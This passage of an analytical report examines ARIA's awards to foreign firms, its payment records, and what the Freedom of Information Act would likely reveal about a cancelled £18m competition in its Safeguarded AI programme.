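| A "venture cafe" company | £5.4m | Networking events for investors and entrepreneurs | It set up its British arm on the day it won | None reported |
| Motif Neurotech | £5m | A wearable device for mental health | It had already raised over £13m privately | More than half the award pays a British partner, and a new subsidiary employs engineers in London |

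Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how such awards served ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that "over 80% of our funding goes to UK-based teams" and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific skills to Britain, with contractual protections to keep the benefits there.

The two percentages are compatible, since 13 per cent could go to American firms and more than 80 per cent to British ones. The journalists and ARIA may also classify the same firm differently. For example, the journalists could count a company with American owners and a new London office as American, while ARIA counts it as UK-based.

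A newly registered subsidiary is weak evidence of anything improper. ARIA allows foreign teams to win funding on a plan to set up in Britain, so a firm has little reason to register a company there before it expects the money. What the firm does afterwards matters more, but most of the evidence for that comes from the firms themselves. Fifty Years' figures need more explanation, because if its 12 British staff accounted for all of the £5m, they would cost more than £400,000 each. The total may include people at companies it supports.

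Outsiders also find ARIA's contractual protections hard to check, because the fee on sales in its standard contract depends on where the recipient is incorporated. Amin and Wichers describe the £6m recipient as Normal Computing Ltd, set up in Britain. But ARIA's payment lists for January to September 2025 name Normal Computing Corporation, which appears to be the American parent, as the recipient of about £2.4m. An outsider would need the signed agreement to know which company owes what.

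Award totals can overstate what a firm has received, because ARIA pays in arrears. Rain received about £708,000 in the first half of 2025, according to ARIA's published lists for January to March and April to June. ARIA later closed one of Rain's two contracts, so the firm may never receive most of the nearly £9m in awards.

None of the six awards belongs to Safeguarded AI. Motif's is part of a programme on brain technology, Rain and Normal Computing work on AI hardware, and the other three firms run training, fellowships or events. The remaining six firms share roughly £9m, but the article doesn't name them. That would be enough to include the £7.2m in original contracts for Obsidian Systems and Ink & Switch, the two American companies with the largest software awards in Safeguarded AI.

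Nearly half of the money in the programme's software, social and applications calls went abroad, so the journalists' question applies to it whether or not those two firms were in the count. ARIA could answer that the open licences on TA1 software let British users benefit wherever its developers live. It could also point to a shortage of British specialists, but outsiders can't test that without information on the losing bids.

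### A test on the cancelled £18m competition

The table compares what outsiders can find out about the original TA2 with what they might have learned if the Freedom of Information Act had covered ARIA. The last column is a forecast, because each answer would depend on the exact request and what ARIA recorded.

| Question | What public records show | What the Act would probably have added |
|---|---|---|
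| Who won Phase 1? | Two probable names | All the names and amounts |
| Why did ARIA stop? | Dalrymple's account in an interview | Some emails and papers |
| When did it decide? | Late September or October 2025, most likely | The date |
| How many teams bid for the £18m? | Nothing | The number |
| Who reviewed the bids? | Nothing beyond general rules | Perhaps senior staff, but few outside experts |
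| How did the bids score? | Nothing | Any scores ARIA had recorded, after a dispute |
| What did the losing teams propose? | Nothing | Very little |
| Did ARIA compensate any bidders? | Nothing | Whether it did, and the total |

The two probable Phase 1 winners, the Manufacturing Technology Centre and Recursive Safeguarding, account for only £206,725 of the £1m budget. A third may be Conjecture, an AI company that ARIA paid £25,594 in September 2025. Conjecture appears in none of ARIA's award lists from January to September that year, and the payment could instead have been for an older or smaller award.

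ARIA would have found it hard to justify withholding the winners' names or the number of bids. It gave Amin both for Scoping Our Planet, while denying that the EIR required it to. In that case, 11 of 140 applications succeeded, or about one in 13. The number of bids for the original TA2 would show how many people had prepared long proposals for a competition with no winner.

A request for the reasons for the cancellation would be more contested. A public body can withhold information under section 36 of the Act if a senior "qualified person" believes that release would harm the conduct of public affairs, for example by making staff less frank. For most bodies this is subject to a public interest test. When UKRI used the exemption in the case about doctoral centres, the Upper Tribunal upheld a decision to favour transparency and to give the qualified person's opinion little weight because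 it was brief and gave few reasons. ARIA could have made the same argument about the exchange in which its chief technology officer proposed stopping immediately, but it would have needed to explain what harm release would do.

Scores raise the same issue, though there may be none to release, since ARIA seems to have stopped before completing its review. The names of outside reviewers are personal data, which section 40 protects when disclosure would be unfair to them. Reviewers who expected confidentiality would have a good claim to it. ARIA could still have released the number of reviewers and how many withdrew because of a conflict of interest.

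The losing proposals would have the strongest protection. Section 41 covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, if they could sue over its release. The Upper Tribunal ruled that the test is whether the supplier expected confidentiality and had a substantial concern to preserve it. Only an exceptional public interest can override the exemption. A bid for the £18m contained a research plan, the names of possible recruits and promises from donors, all of which a team would expect ARIA to keep private. ARIA had reserved the right to share general ideas about governance among the bidders, which weakens the claim to confidentiality for those ideas only. Section 43, on commercial interests, would protect some of the same material.

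A request under the Act would also have been slow if ARIA had resisted it. The request to BEIS took 11 months to decide, and the Upper Tribunal sent part of the UKRI dispute back to a lower tribunal in April 2026. A losing bidder has at most three months to seek judicial review, so evidence from a contested request would probably arrive too late. The Act would be more useful to journalists, MPs and researchers studying how ARIA spends money over several years.

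ARIA could answer half of the questions in the table without a change in the law. It could publish the Phase 1 winners, the date of the decision, the number of bids and whether it compensated anyone, without revealing a losing team's ideas or a reviewer's name.
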